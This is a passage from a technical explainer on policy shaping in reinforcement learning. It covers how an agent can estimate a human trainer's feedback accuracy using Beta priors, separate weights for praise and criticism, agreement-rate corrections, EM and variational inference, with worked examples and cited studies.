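This treats C as if the test had measured it exactly. To allow for the uncertainty, the designer can average the probability of the three labels over all the values of C that Beta(17,5) allows. If the action is the best one, all three labels are correct, and the average of C³ is

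(17 × 18 × 19) / (22 × 23 × 24) = 0.479

If it is not, all three are mistakes, and the average of (1−C)³ is

(5 × 6 × 7) / (22 × 23 × 24) = 0.017

Averaging over the trainer's possible accuracies gives odds of about 28 to 1, lower than the odds from using the mean, because all three labels come from the same trainer. If that trainer is less accurate than the test suggested, all three labels are weaker evidence than they seemed. Compared with using the mean, averaging raises the estimated probability of three mistakes in a row by 47%, but that of three correct labels by only 4%.

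Each repeated label also raises the odds by a smaller factor than the one before. The first "right" multiplies the odds by 17/5 = 3.4, the second by 18/6 = 3, and the third by 19/7 = 2.7. If the action is bad, the first two labels were mistakes, which would mean the trainer is less accurate than expected and a third mistake would be less surprising. By the tenth "right" the multiplier is down to 1.9. Ten in a row give odds of about 5,300 to 1, compared with 206,000 to 1 when the accuracy is fixed at its mean.

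Averaging also uses the full label counts, not only their difference Δ. Two "right" labels and no "wrong" ones give odds of 10 to 1, while seven "right" and five "wrong" give only 4.6 to 1. Fixing Ĉ at the mean gives 11.6 to 1 in both cases.

The same method works when only one action can be best. For each action, count the labels that would be correct if it were the best (every "right" on that action and every "wrong" on the others), and call this number k. Call the number of remaining labels m. Then

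π_F(s,a) ∝ B(17 + k, 5 + m)

where B is the Beta function, which standard numerical libraries provide. This treats each state separately, although labels from other states also contain information about C, which an agent could use by updating the Beta distribution during training.

Averaging matters most after a short test and makes little difference after a long one. If the trainer got 160 out of 200 labels right, three "right" labels give odds of 57 to 1 with averaging and 61 to 1 without it.

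### Separate weights for praise and criticism

Using a single C means assuming that the trainer recognises good and bad actions equally well, but many people lean towards praise. In the Mountain Car study, about 66% of the labels were positive on average, and all ten trainers gave more praise than criticism.

Let p be the probability that the trainer calls the best action "right", and q the probability that the trainer calls any other action "right". If an action has u "right" labels and v "wrong" ones, this record has a probability proportional to p^u·(1−p)^v if the action is the best and q^u·(1−q)^v if it is not. Dividing the first by the second and taking logarithms gives the total evidence for the action:

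u·ln(p/q) + v·ln((1−p)/(1−q))

So a "right" label has weight ln(p/q), and a "wrong" label has weight ln((1−p)/(1−q)), which is negative for a useful trainer. If p = C and q = 1−C, the two weights become +w and −w, as in Advise. With several actions, the feedback policy is still a softmax, but each action's score is the expression above instead of w·Δ.

Suppose a trainer praises 95% of good actions and also 40% of bad ones. A "right" then has weight ln(0.95/0.40) = 0.865 and multiplies the odds that the action is good by 2.4. A "wrong" has weight ln(0.05/0.60) = −2.48 and divides those odds by 12. If half the actions in the test are good, the trainer labels (95% + 60%)/2 = 77.5% of them correctly. Using a single C of 0.775 gives weights of ±1.24, which is too high for praise and about half the correct size for criticism.

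This can reverse the agent's decision. After five "right" labels and two "wrong" ones, an agent with the single C would put the odds that the action is the best at 41 to 1 in favor. With the two correct weights, the odds are almost 2 to 1 against.

A single C also depends on which actions are in the test. The same trainer would score 88% if four out of five actions were good, and 67% if only one in five were. An agent's actions usually improve as it learns, so this trainer's C would rise during training even if the trainer never changed. The rates p and q would stay the same, which is a good reason to measure them separately.

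With real people, though, the rates may change during training. MacGlashan and colleagues asked online volunteers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain cells. In the third episode, the dog always took a route that was safe but too long. On a scale from −50 to 50, volunteers gave its first step an average of +9.8 if the dog had crossed the forbidden cells in the first two episodes, −18.3 if it had taken the long route, and −10.8 if it had taken the best one. Trainers who behave this way have a high q while the agent is bad and a lower q once it improves. The volunteers used a slider with many values, but the sign of their feedback changed as well as its size. A designer who tests the trainer on a nearly finished agent will therefore probably give too much weight to praise early in training, and may need to repeat the test later.

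Measuring two rates requires more labels, especially for criticism, because its weight depends on how often the trainer mistakenly criticises a good action, which a generous trainer rarely does. If the trainer above labels 20 good actions and 20 bad ones, we expect 19 and 8 "right" labels. With uniform priors, the mean estimates of p and q are then 20/22 and 9/22, and a first "wrong" has weight −1.87 instead of −2.48. The estimated weight is closer to zero because it is based on a single mistaken criticism.

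The test can measure the weight of silence in the same way. This weight is ln(p/q), where p is how often the trainer stays silent after the best action and q is how often the trainer stays silent after other actions. If p is 40% and q is 20%, silence has a weight of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 in favour of the action.

### When more than one action is good

The test compares the trainer's labels with a list of correct answers, so the estimate of C depends on that list. Suppose a state has four actions, two of them equally good, but the list contains only one of the two. A flawless trainer praises both. If the test includes each action equally often, a quarter of this trainer's labels count as wrong, and the estimate of C is 0.75.

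It is usually better to accept every good action as correct. The formula behind Advise still assumes one best action per state, so the agent may prefer whichever good action has received more praise. That preference does no harm if the actions are equally good, but an estimate of 0.75 for a flawless trainer would make the agent far too slow to give up bad actions.

However, trainers may have reasons to prefer one good action over another. Sahni, Harrison and colleagues (2016), in *Policy shaping in domains with multiple optimal policies*, asked people about a grid on which exploring one region was risky. Of the participants, 60% preferred to discourage the agent from exploring that region, and 40% had no preference. If the list includes both routes, the first group's criticism of the risky route looks like error.

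That criticism can still help the agent learn. In their workshop follow-up, Sahni and colleagues compared simulated trainers on a larger grid with pits, where 57 states had two optimal actions each. Agents learned faster from a trainer who approved of only one safe policy than from a trainer who approved of every optimal action. The second trainer did better when the agents started each episode at a random place, because the agents needed to know what to do everywhere. All of these trainers were programs, so the follow-up doesn't measure how accurate people's labels are. The designer should ask trainers what they mean to encourage before writing the list of correct answers.

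### The 2015 study with human teachers

Cederborg and colleagues ran a study with 26 volunteers whose design would suit such a test. Each volunteer first played Pac-Man for five minutes and practised labelling on one video. They then watched five-minute videos of games on two other boards and pressed one key for "correct action" and another for "bad action". Pac-Man paused briefly after each move, which gave people time to judge it. The experimenters had played the games beforehand, so every volunteer labelled the same moves.

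The instructions for this first round didn't mention silence. Afterwards, half the volunteers read that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and the other half read that Pac-Man would take it to mean it could have done better. All the volunteers then labelled the same games again, shown in mirror image so that they wouldn't recognise the games.

To measure how useful the labels were, the researchers gave each volunteer's labels to new Q-learning agents and averaged the agents' scores over 1,000 games. They repeated this 30 times for each set of labels.

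| Source of labels | Board 2 | Board 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated trainer | 444 | 372 |
| People, no instructions about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means "good" | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means "could be better" | 459 | 410 |

The published margins of error are small, about 1 point on Board 2 and 4 points on Board 3 for the first group of people. But they are calculated as if all 780 runs were independent, even though each volunteer's labels were used in 30 of them. They therefore understate the uncertainty about how another group of people would do.

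Telling people that silence meant "good" made their labels less useful, so that agents trained on them did about as well as those trained by the simulated trainer. Agents did better when they counted silence as "right", even if the volunteers had been told that it meant the opposite. Cederborg and colleagues warn that this may be due to the videos, which showed moves that were better than random. Labelling every move "good" worked better than labelling every move "bad", so counting silence as praise steered agents towards moves that the experimenters had chosen. An agent that receives labels on its own clumsy early moves would not have this advantage.

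Everyone labelled the same moves, so checking their labels against a list of the winning moves would have given a separate C for each person. The study reports no such figures, so designers should not treat its assumed Ĉ of 0.7 as the typical accuracy of a human trainer.

### Choosing a value within the range

An agent that averages over the Beta distribution doesn't need a single Ĉ. For an agent that needs one, the choice should depend on the number of labels expected in each state. The table gives four options after a test in which 16 of 20 labels were correct.

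| Ĉ | Position in Beta(17,5) | Chance that C is at least this high | Label weight | Net labels to overturn a 10-to-1 belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | Bottom of the 95% range | 97.5% | 0.33 | 8 |
| 0.72 | Lower quartile | 75% | 0.93 | 3 |
| 0.77 | Mean | 54% | 1.22 | 2 |
| 0.92 | Top of the 95% range | 2.5% | 2.41 | 1 |

The third column matters because labels never increase the average odds against the better of two actions as long as Ĉ is no higher than C. This protection matters most when labels are sparse, say three per state. The lower quartile is a reasonable compromise because it gives a 75% chance of this protection, and each label keeps about three quarters of the weight it would have at the mean. At the bottom of the range, the protection is nearly certain, but three labels could hardly ever change the agent's choice.

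The choice of Ĉ matters less when labels are plentiful. If a trainer with C = 0.8 labels the best action 50 times, its expected net count is 30, which gives odds of about 18,000 to 1 over an unlabelled action even at Ĉ = 0.58. A higher value mainly helps the agent become confident sooner, so the mean is a sensible default. A designer who follows the advice of Griffith and colleagues to overestimate should go no higher than the raw share of 0.80, which is slightly above the mean. At 0.92, a single mistaken label can outweigh a correct 10-to-1 belief.

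If the trainer tends to give the same label each time a move is repeated, the designer should choose a value for C as if there were few labels, even when there are many. If the range for C includes one half, no value in it is safe, and the trainer should label more test actions before the agent uses any of the labels.

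## Inferring accuracy from agreement with the agent's own experience

Testing the trainer before training requires actions already known to be right or wrong, and the result can go out of date once training starts. An agent that learns from reward gradually works out some of the right answers itself. It can then compare the trainer's labels with its own view of each action and estimate C from how often they agree. But the agent is unreliable too, especially early on, so when they disagree, either could be wrong.

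### Correcting the agreement rate

Suppose that whenever the trainer labels an action, the agent also judges, from reward alone, whether that action is the best one. The agent is right with probability q and the trainer with probability C, and their mistakes are independent. There are only two possible verdicts, so they agree when both are right or both are wrong. The agreement rate A is therefore

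A = qC + (1−q)(1−C)

and solving for C gives

C = (A + q − 1) / (2q − 1)

With q = 0.6 and C = 0.8, the agreement rate is 0.48 + 0.08 = 0.56. An agent that used 0.56 as its estimate of C would give each label about a sixth of its correct weight. The formula recovers the correct value of C, since (0.56 + 0.6 − 1)/0.2 = 0.8.

Raw agreement understates a good trainer because the agent's mistakes also show up as disagreements. The same relation can be written as

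2A − 1 = (2q − 1)(2C − 1)

where each bracket runs from −1 for a judge who is always wrong, through 0 for a coin flip, to 1 for a judge who is always right. The agent's 0.2 times the trainer's 0.6 is 0.12, which puts A only slightly above one half. If q is exactly 0.5, the right-hand side is zero for every C, and the agreement rate contains no information about the trainer.

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) reviews the method, which dates from 1978. In policy shaping, a correct label corresponds to having the disease, and the agent's agreement corresponds to a positive test. The test's sensitivity (the chance of a positive result in someone who is ill) and specificity (the chance of a negative result in someone who is not) both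 equal q.

Their variance formula shows how much less precise the estimate of C becomes when the agent is unreliable. If q is known, the standard error of the estimate is the standard error of the agreement rate divided by 2q − 1. At q = 0.6, this multiplies the sampling error by five. The table applies the formula to a trainer with C = 0.8 whose labels are all on different actions. The last column gives the number of labels needed to match the precision of a test with 100 checked labels.

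| q | Agreement rate A | Standard error of C after 100 labels | Labels needed to match 100 checked ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.05 | 190 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 570 |
| 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 3,850 |
| 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 15,600 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | unlimited | never |

At q = 0.6, 100 labels are nearly useless for estimating the trainer's accuracy. Almost one time in five, the estimate is above 1, which is impossible for an accuracy, and about one time in ten it is below one half, even though this trainer is good.

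The formula also requires a value for q, which nobody has measured. Suppose the agent is right 60% of the time but behaves as if it were right 90% of the time. The agreement rate is still 0.56, but the formula now gives C = 0.575, which is too low because it attributes some of the agent's mistakes to the trainer. The opposite error is easier to notice. If the agent is right 90% of the time but assumes 60%, the agreement rate of 0.74 gives C = 1.7. A probability cannot exceed 1, so q must be wrong.

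Uncertainty about a judge's accuracy can matter more than the number of cases judged. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. Correcting for the test's errors lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that standard error arises because the test's specificity had been checked on only 32 people without HIV.

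Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, study the case in which nobody knows any judge's accuracy. They show that agreement between two judges reveals only the product (2q−1)(2C−1), so a good agent with a poor trainer looks the same as a poor agent with a good trainer. A third judge resolves this ambiguity if the three make independent mistakes and none performs exactly at chance.

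Suppose a second trainer joins, and the three pairs agree at these rates: the agent and trainer 1 at 56%, the agent and trainer 2 at 54%, and the two trainers at 62%. The corresponding products are 0.12, 0.08 and 0.24. For trainer 1,

(2C − 1)² = 0.12 × 0.24 / 0.08 = 0.36

so 2C − 1 is either 0.6 or −0.6, and C is either 0.8 or 0.2. The same calculation gives 0.7 or 0.3 for trainer 2, and 0.6 or 0.4 for the agent. Choosing between the two sets of answers takes an assumption, and Bonald and Combes assume that the judges are better than chance on average.

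This method takes a lot of data. If two trainers each comment independently on a fifth of the agent's actions, both will comment on only 4% of them. Halving how far every judge's accuracy is from chance multiplies the number of cases needed by roughly sixteen, according to bounds proved by Bonald and Combes.

### Estimating C from the labels on one action

A single q is a crude summary of what an agent knows. The agent may have visited one state hundreds of times and another only once, and π_R can reflect that difference for each action.

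*Online Feature Selection for Activity Recognition Using Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Feedback* (Yamagata, Santos-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019) uses π_R in this way. The agent ran on a wristband that recognises what its wearer is doing. Every five seconds it chose between a low-power and a higher-power way of processing its motion data. The "trainers" were infrared motion sensors and depth cameras elsewhere in the home, and nobody knew beforehand how accurate their feedback would be.

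If the agent knew whether an action was optimal, estimating C would be a matter of counting. Four "right" labels and one "wrong" on an optimal action are 80% correct, and the same labels on any other action are 20% correct. And if the agent knew C, it could use the labels to work out whether the action was optimal. It knows neither, so Yamagata and colleagues treat "this action is optimal" as a hidden variable and apply expectation-maximization (EM), which alternates between the two calculations:

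1. Start with Ĉ = 0.5.
2. In the E-step, combine π_R with the labels to get P1, the probability that the action is optimal if the trainer's accuracy is Ĉ. The probability that it is not optimal is P0 = 1 − P1.
3. In the M-step, update Ĉ to the expected share of correct labels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until Ĉ stops changing.

The E-step is Bayes' rule with π_R as the prior:

P1 = π_R·Ĉ^Δ / (π_R·Ĉ^Δ + (1−π_R)·(1−Ĉ)^Δ)

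The M-step, with h⁺ for the number of "right" labels and h⁻ for the number of "wrong" ones, is

Ĉ = (P1·h⁺ + P0·h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻)

Each "right" label adds to the numerator the probability that the action is optimal, and each "wrong" label adds the probability that it isn't. This estimate maximises the expected log-likelihood, which is k·ln C + m·ln(1−C) plus a constant, where k and m are the expected numbers of correct and mistaken labels. The slope, k/C − m/(1−C), is zero when C = k/(k+m).

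A program has to skip actions without labels, because they give zero divided by zero in the M-step. The E-step must use the experience policy π_R, because the policy that the agent acts on already includes the labels, and using it would partly compare the labels with themselves.

Erskine and colleagues trace this way of estimating accuracy to a 1979 paper by Dawid and Skene, who had several people's judgements of the same cases but did not know the correct answers. *Convergence Behavior of an Adversarial Weak Supervision Method* (2024) sets out a simple version with one accuracy per judge. It starts with the majority vote as its guess for each case, scores each judge against the current guesses, and then weights the judges by their scores to improve the guesses. With a single trainer there is no majority vote, so the agent has to compare the trainer's feedback with its own experience instead.

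### Four "right" labels and one "wrong"

Suppose the trainer has labelled one action "right" four times and "wrong" once, so Δ = 3, and has labelled no other action in that state. From its own experience, the agent gives the action a π_R of 0.7.

At Ĉ = 0.5 the labels carry no weight, so the first E-step leaves P1 at 0.7. The first M-step gives

Ĉ = (0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 1) / 5 = 0.62

Like the raw agreement rate, this figure is low because the agent may be wrong. In the next round, the labels now affect the odds that the action is optimal, which become (0.7/0.3) × (0.62/0.38)³, or about 10 to 1. P1 therefore rises to 0.91 and Ĉ to 0.75. A higher Ĉ makes the praise stronger evidence that the action is optimal, which raises Ĉ further. Ĉ levels off just below 0.8, the share of "right" labels.

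The table shows the same five labels with other values of π_R. In the last column, the state has four actions that the agent considers equally likely to be the best.

| Round | π_R = 0.7 | π_R = 0.3 | π_R = 0.5 (two actions) | π_R = 0.25 (four actions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
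| 4 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Limit | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

With π_R = 0.3, the agent's own experience indicates that the action is probably not the best. The repeated praise therefore appears mistaken, and the estimate of the trainer's accuracy settles near 0.20. Each value in this column is one minus the corresponding value for π_R = 0.7.

The strength of the agent's preference barely affects the final estimate of the trainer's accuracy. At π_R = 0.51 the estimate still rises to 0.79, although it takes about nine rounds instead of four. A tiny preference, which might come from one lucky reward, therefore leads to almost the same estimate as a well-founded belief.

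The estimator gives its most extreme values when all the labels agree. After a single "right" label on an action with π_R = 0.7, the estimate passes 0.99 by the sixth round and keeps rising towards 1. If π_R were 0.3, the same label would make the estimate fall towards 0. One label isn't enough evidence that a trainer is always right or always wrong, so the agent has to average the estimate from one action with those from other states before using it.

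The 2019 algorithm stops only when two successive values of Ĉ are exactly equal. For the first column of the table, this takes about 17 rounds at ordinary computer precision. Stopping when the change is below 0.001 takes five rounds and gives the same answer to two decimal places.

### Why the labels fit two opposite trainers

As in the derivation of Advise, the probability of the labels is proportional to C^h⁺·(1−C)^h⁻ if the action is optimal and to (1−C)^h⁺·C^h⁻ if it isn't. Swapping both "optimal" with "not optimal" and C with 1−C leaves this probability unchanged. For example, four "right" labels and one "wrong" label are equally probable whether an 80% accurate trainer is judging an optimal action or a 20% accurate trainer is judging one that isn't optimal.

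More labels on the same action don't help to choose between the two candidate accuracies. Forty "right" and ten "wrong" labels would narrow the candidates to values very close to 0.8 and 0.2, but both would fit the labels equally well. Choosing between them requires information from outside the labels, which in this estimator is π_R.

When π_R = 0.5, that information is missing and the estimate of C stays at 0.5. This is not evidence that the trainer is guessing, because 0.5 is the lowest point between two equally high peaks in the likelihood of the five labels, near C = 0.79 and C = 0.21. EM starts at 0.5, where the slope of the likelihood is zero, so it does not move. If it started at 0.51, it would climb to 0.79.

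Whether there are two peaks depends on how lopsided the labels are. With π_R = 0.5, two peaks appear only if Δ² is larger than the number of labels. Four "right" labels and one "wrong" give two peaks, because Δ² is 9 and there are 5 labels. With three "right" and two "wrong", Δ² is only 1, and the best-fitting value is 0.5.

The two peaks also show that EM's confident answer has little support. At π_R = 0.7, the likelihood is only 2.2 times as high at the upper peak as at the lower one, and almost all of that advantage comes from the agent's own prior odds of 7 to 3. Yet EM gives Ĉ = 0.80 and P1 = 0.99. If the agent instead treats every C between 0 and 1 as equally plausible and averages over them, the probability that the action is optimal stays at exactly 0.7, the same as without feedback, and the average value of C is 0.59. An agent with no idea whether its trainer is reliable can't learn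 which actions are good from that trainer's labels on one action.

Researchers who combine crowdsourced labels face the same ambiguity and resolve it with an assumption. *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation* (2014) lists three common choices: that every judge is right at least half the time, that the judges are right at least half the time on average, or that one particular judge is right at least half the time. Yamagata and colleagues in effect make the third assumption about the agent itself, so an agent that is wrong more often than right will tend to mistake an accurate trainer for an inaccurate one, and vice versa.

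The starting point for EM can also reflect an assumption. *Learning from Imperfect Annotations* (2020) starts from a majority vote and calls this "symmetry-breaking initialization". *The Extended Dawid-Skene Model* (2019) starts by assuming that most annotators label consistently. On held-out data, this start produced better fits than the best of 30 random starts.

Starting EM at Ĉ = 0.8 would do the same for a single trainer, but only if there is an upper peak for EM to reach. For the five labels above, EM then converges to 0.79 at π_R = 0.5 and to 0.76 at π_R = 0.3. At π_R = 0.25 the upper peak has disappeared, and EM converges to 0.20 from every starting value strictly between 0 and 1. Erskine and colleagues instead give C a prior that favours accurate trainers and influences the estimate in every round.

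### States with more than two actions

With four equally likely actions, each has only a 25% chance of being the best, so the estimator starts with odds of 3 to 1 that the praise is mistaken and then becomes nearly certain of it. This differs from the case of two equally likely actions, even though the agent knows nothing in either case.

This bet makes sense as an average over many states. If a trainer with C = 0.8 labels actions chosen at random from four, 65% of the labels will be "wrong", because three of the four actions are wrong. An agent that judged every action "not the best" would be right 75% of the time and would agree with the trainer 65% of the time. The agreement formula then gives (0.65 + 0.75 − 1)/0.5 = 0.8, the trainer's true accuracy. So an agent can estimate its trainer's accuracy without knowing which action is best, provided that each state has exactly one best action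 and the labelled actions are a random selection.

Five labels on one action are not such a selection, because the agent is right or wrong about all five together. The calculation also assumes that trainers are equally accurate on good and bad actions, which is not true of people who lean towards praise. It would give an estimated C of 0.17 for a trainer who praised two thirds of randomly chosen actions, roughly the share of praise that the Mountain Car volunteers gave.

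Learning doesn't immediately correct the bias either. When EM starts at 0.5 and an action has more praise than criticism, whether the estimate of C rises or falls depends only on whether π_R for that action is above or below one half. Suppose experience has raised π_R to 0.4 for one action and left it at 0.2 for each of the other three. The agent clearly favours the first action, but praise for it still lowers the estimate of C to about 0.21.

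How quickly π_R exceeds one half depends on how it is computed. Yamagata and colleagues (2021) use the Boltzmann probabilities with which the agent explores, at a temperature of 1.5, in a Pac-Man game where losing subtracts 500 points. All Q-values start close to zero, so π_R is nearly uniform at first. With their learning rate of 0.05, one fatal move lowers that action's Q-value by about 25 points, which makes the action about 17 million times less probable than an untried one. After a single loss, π_R therefore gives the action almost no probability, even if the move was sound and the ghost happened to turn the wrong way.

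Erskine and colleagues use a more cautious calculation to choose which actions trainers should label. They treat each Q-value as normally distributed, with a standard deviation that shrinks with the square root of the number of times the agent has tried the action, and compute the probability that each action has the highest value. If two actions have Q-values 10 points apart, each with a standard deviation of 10, this method gives the action with the higher Q-value a probability of 0.76, while the Boltzmann formula at a temperature of 1.5 gives it 0.999.

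#### What changed in 2021

The 2019 E-step compares two possibilities, that an action is optimal and that it isn't, using only the labels on that action. The 2021 version compares all the actions in the state. Each action's score is its π_R multiplied by the several-action formula for π_F, with Ĉ in place of C. For a given action, P1 is its share of the total score, and P0 is the other actions' combined share. When only one action has labels, as in the worked example, both versions give the same numbers.

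The M-step still counts only the labels on the action in question. This mismatch can keep the procedure from converging. For example, suppose a state has two actions. The first has four "right" labels, one "wrong" label and a π_R of 0.7, and the second has five "right" labels and no "wrong" ones. If Ĉ is high, the second action's stronger praise makes it the probable best, so the praise for the first looks mistaken and Ĉ falls. If Ĉ is low, more praise counts more heavily against an action, so the first action becomes the probable best and Ĉ rises again. The estimate eventually alternates between about 0.74 and 0.33.

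The 2019 stopping rule would never end this loop. The 2021 algorithm also has a limit on the number of rounds, so it would stop, but its answer would depend on whether that limit is odd or even.

These figures use one value of Ĉ for the whole calculation, which is how the 2021 algorithm initialises and updates it. The formulas in the same paper give each action its own Ĉ, so one trainer could have different accuracies within one comparison. Anyone who implements the method has to choose between these readings.

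Using a single Ĉ for the state and counting all of its labels in the M-step removes the problem. In the example, if the first action is the best, 4 of the 10 labels are correct. If the second is the best, 6 of the 10 are. The M-step becomes

Ĉ = (4·P1 + 6·P0) / 10

where P1 now refers to the first action, and the estimate settles at 0.44. That is a sensible answer for a trainer who praised both actions almost every time when only one of them could be the best. With both steps using the same labels, the procedure is also proper EM again, so no round can make the labels less probable than the round before.

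## Combining evidence across states into one running estimate

An accuracy estimate from one action in one state is nearly worthless by itself, because it depends so heavily on whether the agent is right about that action. But Advise assumes that a trainer has the same C in every state, so labels from hundreds of states can all be used to estimate it. If the agent is right about most of those states, only a minority of the estimates are misleading.

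Two published methods pool this evidence. Yamagata and colleagues average the single-action estimates as the agent moves from state to state. Erskine and colleagues fit one probability distribution per trainer to all the labels at once.

### A weighted running average

Each time the agent experiences a state-action pair, it computes the pair's own estimate, C(s,a), by EM and moves the trainer's overall estimate part of the way towards it:

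C ← C + α·(C(s,a) − C)

The rate α lies between 0 and 1. A fixed rate would give a barely explored state as much influence as a well-explored one, so Yamagata and colleagues (2021) derived the rate that minimizes the expected squared error of the new average.

Let σ² be the expected squared error of the current average and σ_sa² that of the new estimate. The new average is (1−α)·C + α·C(s,a), so its error is the same mixture of the two errors. If the errors are independent and at least one of them averages zero, the cross term disappears and the expected squared error is

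(1−α)²·σ² + α²·σ_sa²

The slope of this expression is zero at α = σ²/(σ² + σ_sa²). In terms of precision, which is one divided by the expected squared error (λ = 1/σ² and λ_sa = 1/σ_sa²), the best rate is

α = λ_sa / (λ_sa + λ)

With this rate, the error formula gives a new precision of λ + λ_sa. For example, if the average is 0.6 with precision 300 and the next estimate is 0.8 with precision 100, the agent moves the average a quarter of the way to the new estimate, to 0.65, and λ becomes 400.

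The agent cannot measure λ_sa, because it doesn't know the true C. Yamagata and colleagues replace it with the sum of the absolute Q-values of all actions in the state, multiplied by the number of labels the trainer has given in that state. The agent knows both quantities. The units don't matter, because a constant factor multiplies both λ_sa and λ and cancels.

The Q-values start at zero, so the product and the rate are both zero in a state the agent has learned nothing about. In the Pac-Man game that Yamagata and colleagues used, each step loses 1 point and the learning rate is 0.05, so a first uneventful move changes one Q-value by only 0.05. Later, as the 500-point rewards and penalties for winning and losing spread back to earlier states, the sum can reach hundreds. A thousand early updates with λ_sa = 1 carry as much weight as ten later ones with λ_sa = 100, so the agent's early estimates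 soon have little effect.

#### Where the stand-ins mislead

Yamagata and colleagues warn that the first factor works only if Q-values start at or very near zero. Designers often start them high so that the agent will try every action. If four actions each start at 100, the Q-values in an unvisited state sum to 400, and its labels get a large weight just when π_R contains no information. Measuring how far each Q-value has moved from its starting point, or counting visits, would avoid this.

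Even when Q-values start at zero, their size reflects the stakes as well as the agent's knowledge. If Pac-Man is cornered and all four moves lead to capture, the absolute Q-values may add up to 2,000 although no move is clearly best. With a discount factor of 0.9, a win 20 steps away adds only about an eighth as much to a Q-value as an immediate one, so labels from early in the game get a low weight even after the agent has learned what to do there.

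The label count also overstates the precision of each state's estimate. Suppose the agent is right about 90% of actions, the trainer has C = 0.8, and each state has ten labels, all on one action. The expected squared error is then 0.016 from chance, plus 0.036 from the one state in ten where the estimate centres on 0.2 instead of 0.8. With a hundred labels per state, the error from chance falls to 0.0016, but the other error stays the same. The true precision, which is the inverse of the total expected squared error, rises only from 19 to 27, while the label count used in its place rises tenfold.

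Those misjudged states also bias the average. It tends towards the raw agreement rate, here 0.74, and visiting more states makes it steadier but no closer to 0.8. With an agent this good, the error is tolerable because a label still gets three quarters of its correct weight.

The independence assumption also fails because the agent reuses old labels. If the trainer comments on a fifth of the agent's actions, four out of five visits bring no new label. Yet on each visit the agent feeds the same stored counts into the average and adds to λ as if they were new evidence.

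### How long the average remembers

If λ only ever grew, the rate would shrink towards zero and the estimate would stop moving. Yamagata and colleagues therefore let old precision decay:

λ ← ζ·λ + λ_sa

They say that ζ should be 1 in theory, but that a lower value makes sense if the trainer's accuracy changes or λ_sa is imperfect. They set it to 0.98.

If every update has the same precision c, λ levels off where ζ·λ + c = λ, which gives λ = c/(1−ζ) = 50c. The rate then stays at 1/51. Each update keeps 50/51 of the old average, so an estimate's influence halves after 35 updates and falls to 37% after 50. The average has a short memory of about 50 updates, or about 1/(1−ζ) in general. An agent that makes 25 moves per game in labeled states would mostly forget a game after playing two more.

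Yamagata and colleagues used a simpler rule in 2019. It multiplies a base rate of 1/16 by the ratio of the new estimate's precision to a typical precision, and caps the result at 1. The typical precision is calculated from running averages of the same two stand-ins. They chose 1/16 as a practical compromise between learning quickly and suppressing noise. The table compares the two rules after the 2021 rate has levelled off.

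| Precision of the new estimate compared with a typical one | Rate under the 2019 rule | Rate under the 2021 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 |
| Equal | 0.063 | 0.020 |
| 4 times | 0.25 | 0.074 |
| 16 times | 1 | 0.24 |

The 2019 rule compares the new estimate with one typical estimate, ignoring how many estimates the running average already combines. A single state with sixteen times the usual precision can therefore erase everything the agent had learned about its trainer. When estimates are independent and equally precise, the average's random scatter is nearly a fifth of a single estimate's under the 2019 rule and a tenth under the 2021 rule.

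Three details of the 2021 algorithm can trip up anyone who implements it:

- It starts with C = 0.5 and λ at zero or a small positive number. Zero is a bad choice, because the first estimate then has a rate of 1 and one label can set C close to 0 or 1. If the Q-values are still zero as well, the rate is zero divided by zero.
- In a state without labels λ_sa is zero, which leaves C alone but still shrinks λ by 2%. After 200 such visits in a row, the next typical estimate gets a rate of 0.53 instead of 0.02. The program should skip the whole update on these visits.
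- The label count covers the whole state, while the M-step of EM uses only the labels on one action. If north has 20 labels and east has one, the estimate from east's single label gets the weight of 21. Counting only the labels on the action itself would be safer.

### One distribution per trainer

Erskine and colleagues do not use single-action estimates. They start from a Beta distribution for each trainer's C and use π_R as the prior probability that each action is the best in its state. The exact posterior is hard to compute because the estimate of a trainer's C affects the probabilities for every labelled action, and those probabilities also affect the estimate of C. Variational inference simplifies this by treating the trainers' C values and the best actions as independent. The agent keeps one Beta distribution per trainer and one set of probabilities q(s,a) per state, and alternates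 between updating the two.

Write Beta(a₀, b₀) for a trainer's prior, and h⁺ and h⁻ for that trainer's "right" and "wrong" labels on one action. The algorithm then runs in this order:

1. Set q(s,a) to π_R(s,a) for every state and action.
2. Compute the expected number of correct labels, k, by adding q·h⁺ + (1−q)·h⁻ over all states and actions. Compute the expected number of mistaken ones, m, by adding (1−q)·h⁺ + q·h⁻.
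3. Replace the trainer's distribution with Beta(a₀ + k, b₀ + m).
4. Compute the averages of ln C and ln(1−C) under this distribution. They are ψ(a₀ + k) − ψ(N) and ψ(b₀ + m) − ψ(N), where N = a₀ + b₀ + k + m.
5. Recompute q(s,a) as π_R(s,a)·e^(ŵ·Δ), rescaled to add up to one in each state. The label weight ŵ is the difference between the two averages, ψ(a₀ + k) − ψ(b₀ + m).
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the averages in step 4 stop changing or the program reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

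ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. Standard numerical libraries include it, and ψ(x) is close to ln x − 1/(2x) unless x is small. With several trainers, step 5 sums ŵ·Δ over all of them.

Step 5 is Advise with a learned label weight. The agent then chooses each action with probability q(s,a). It must not multiply q by π_R again, because step 5 already includes π_R.

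#### Two states worked through

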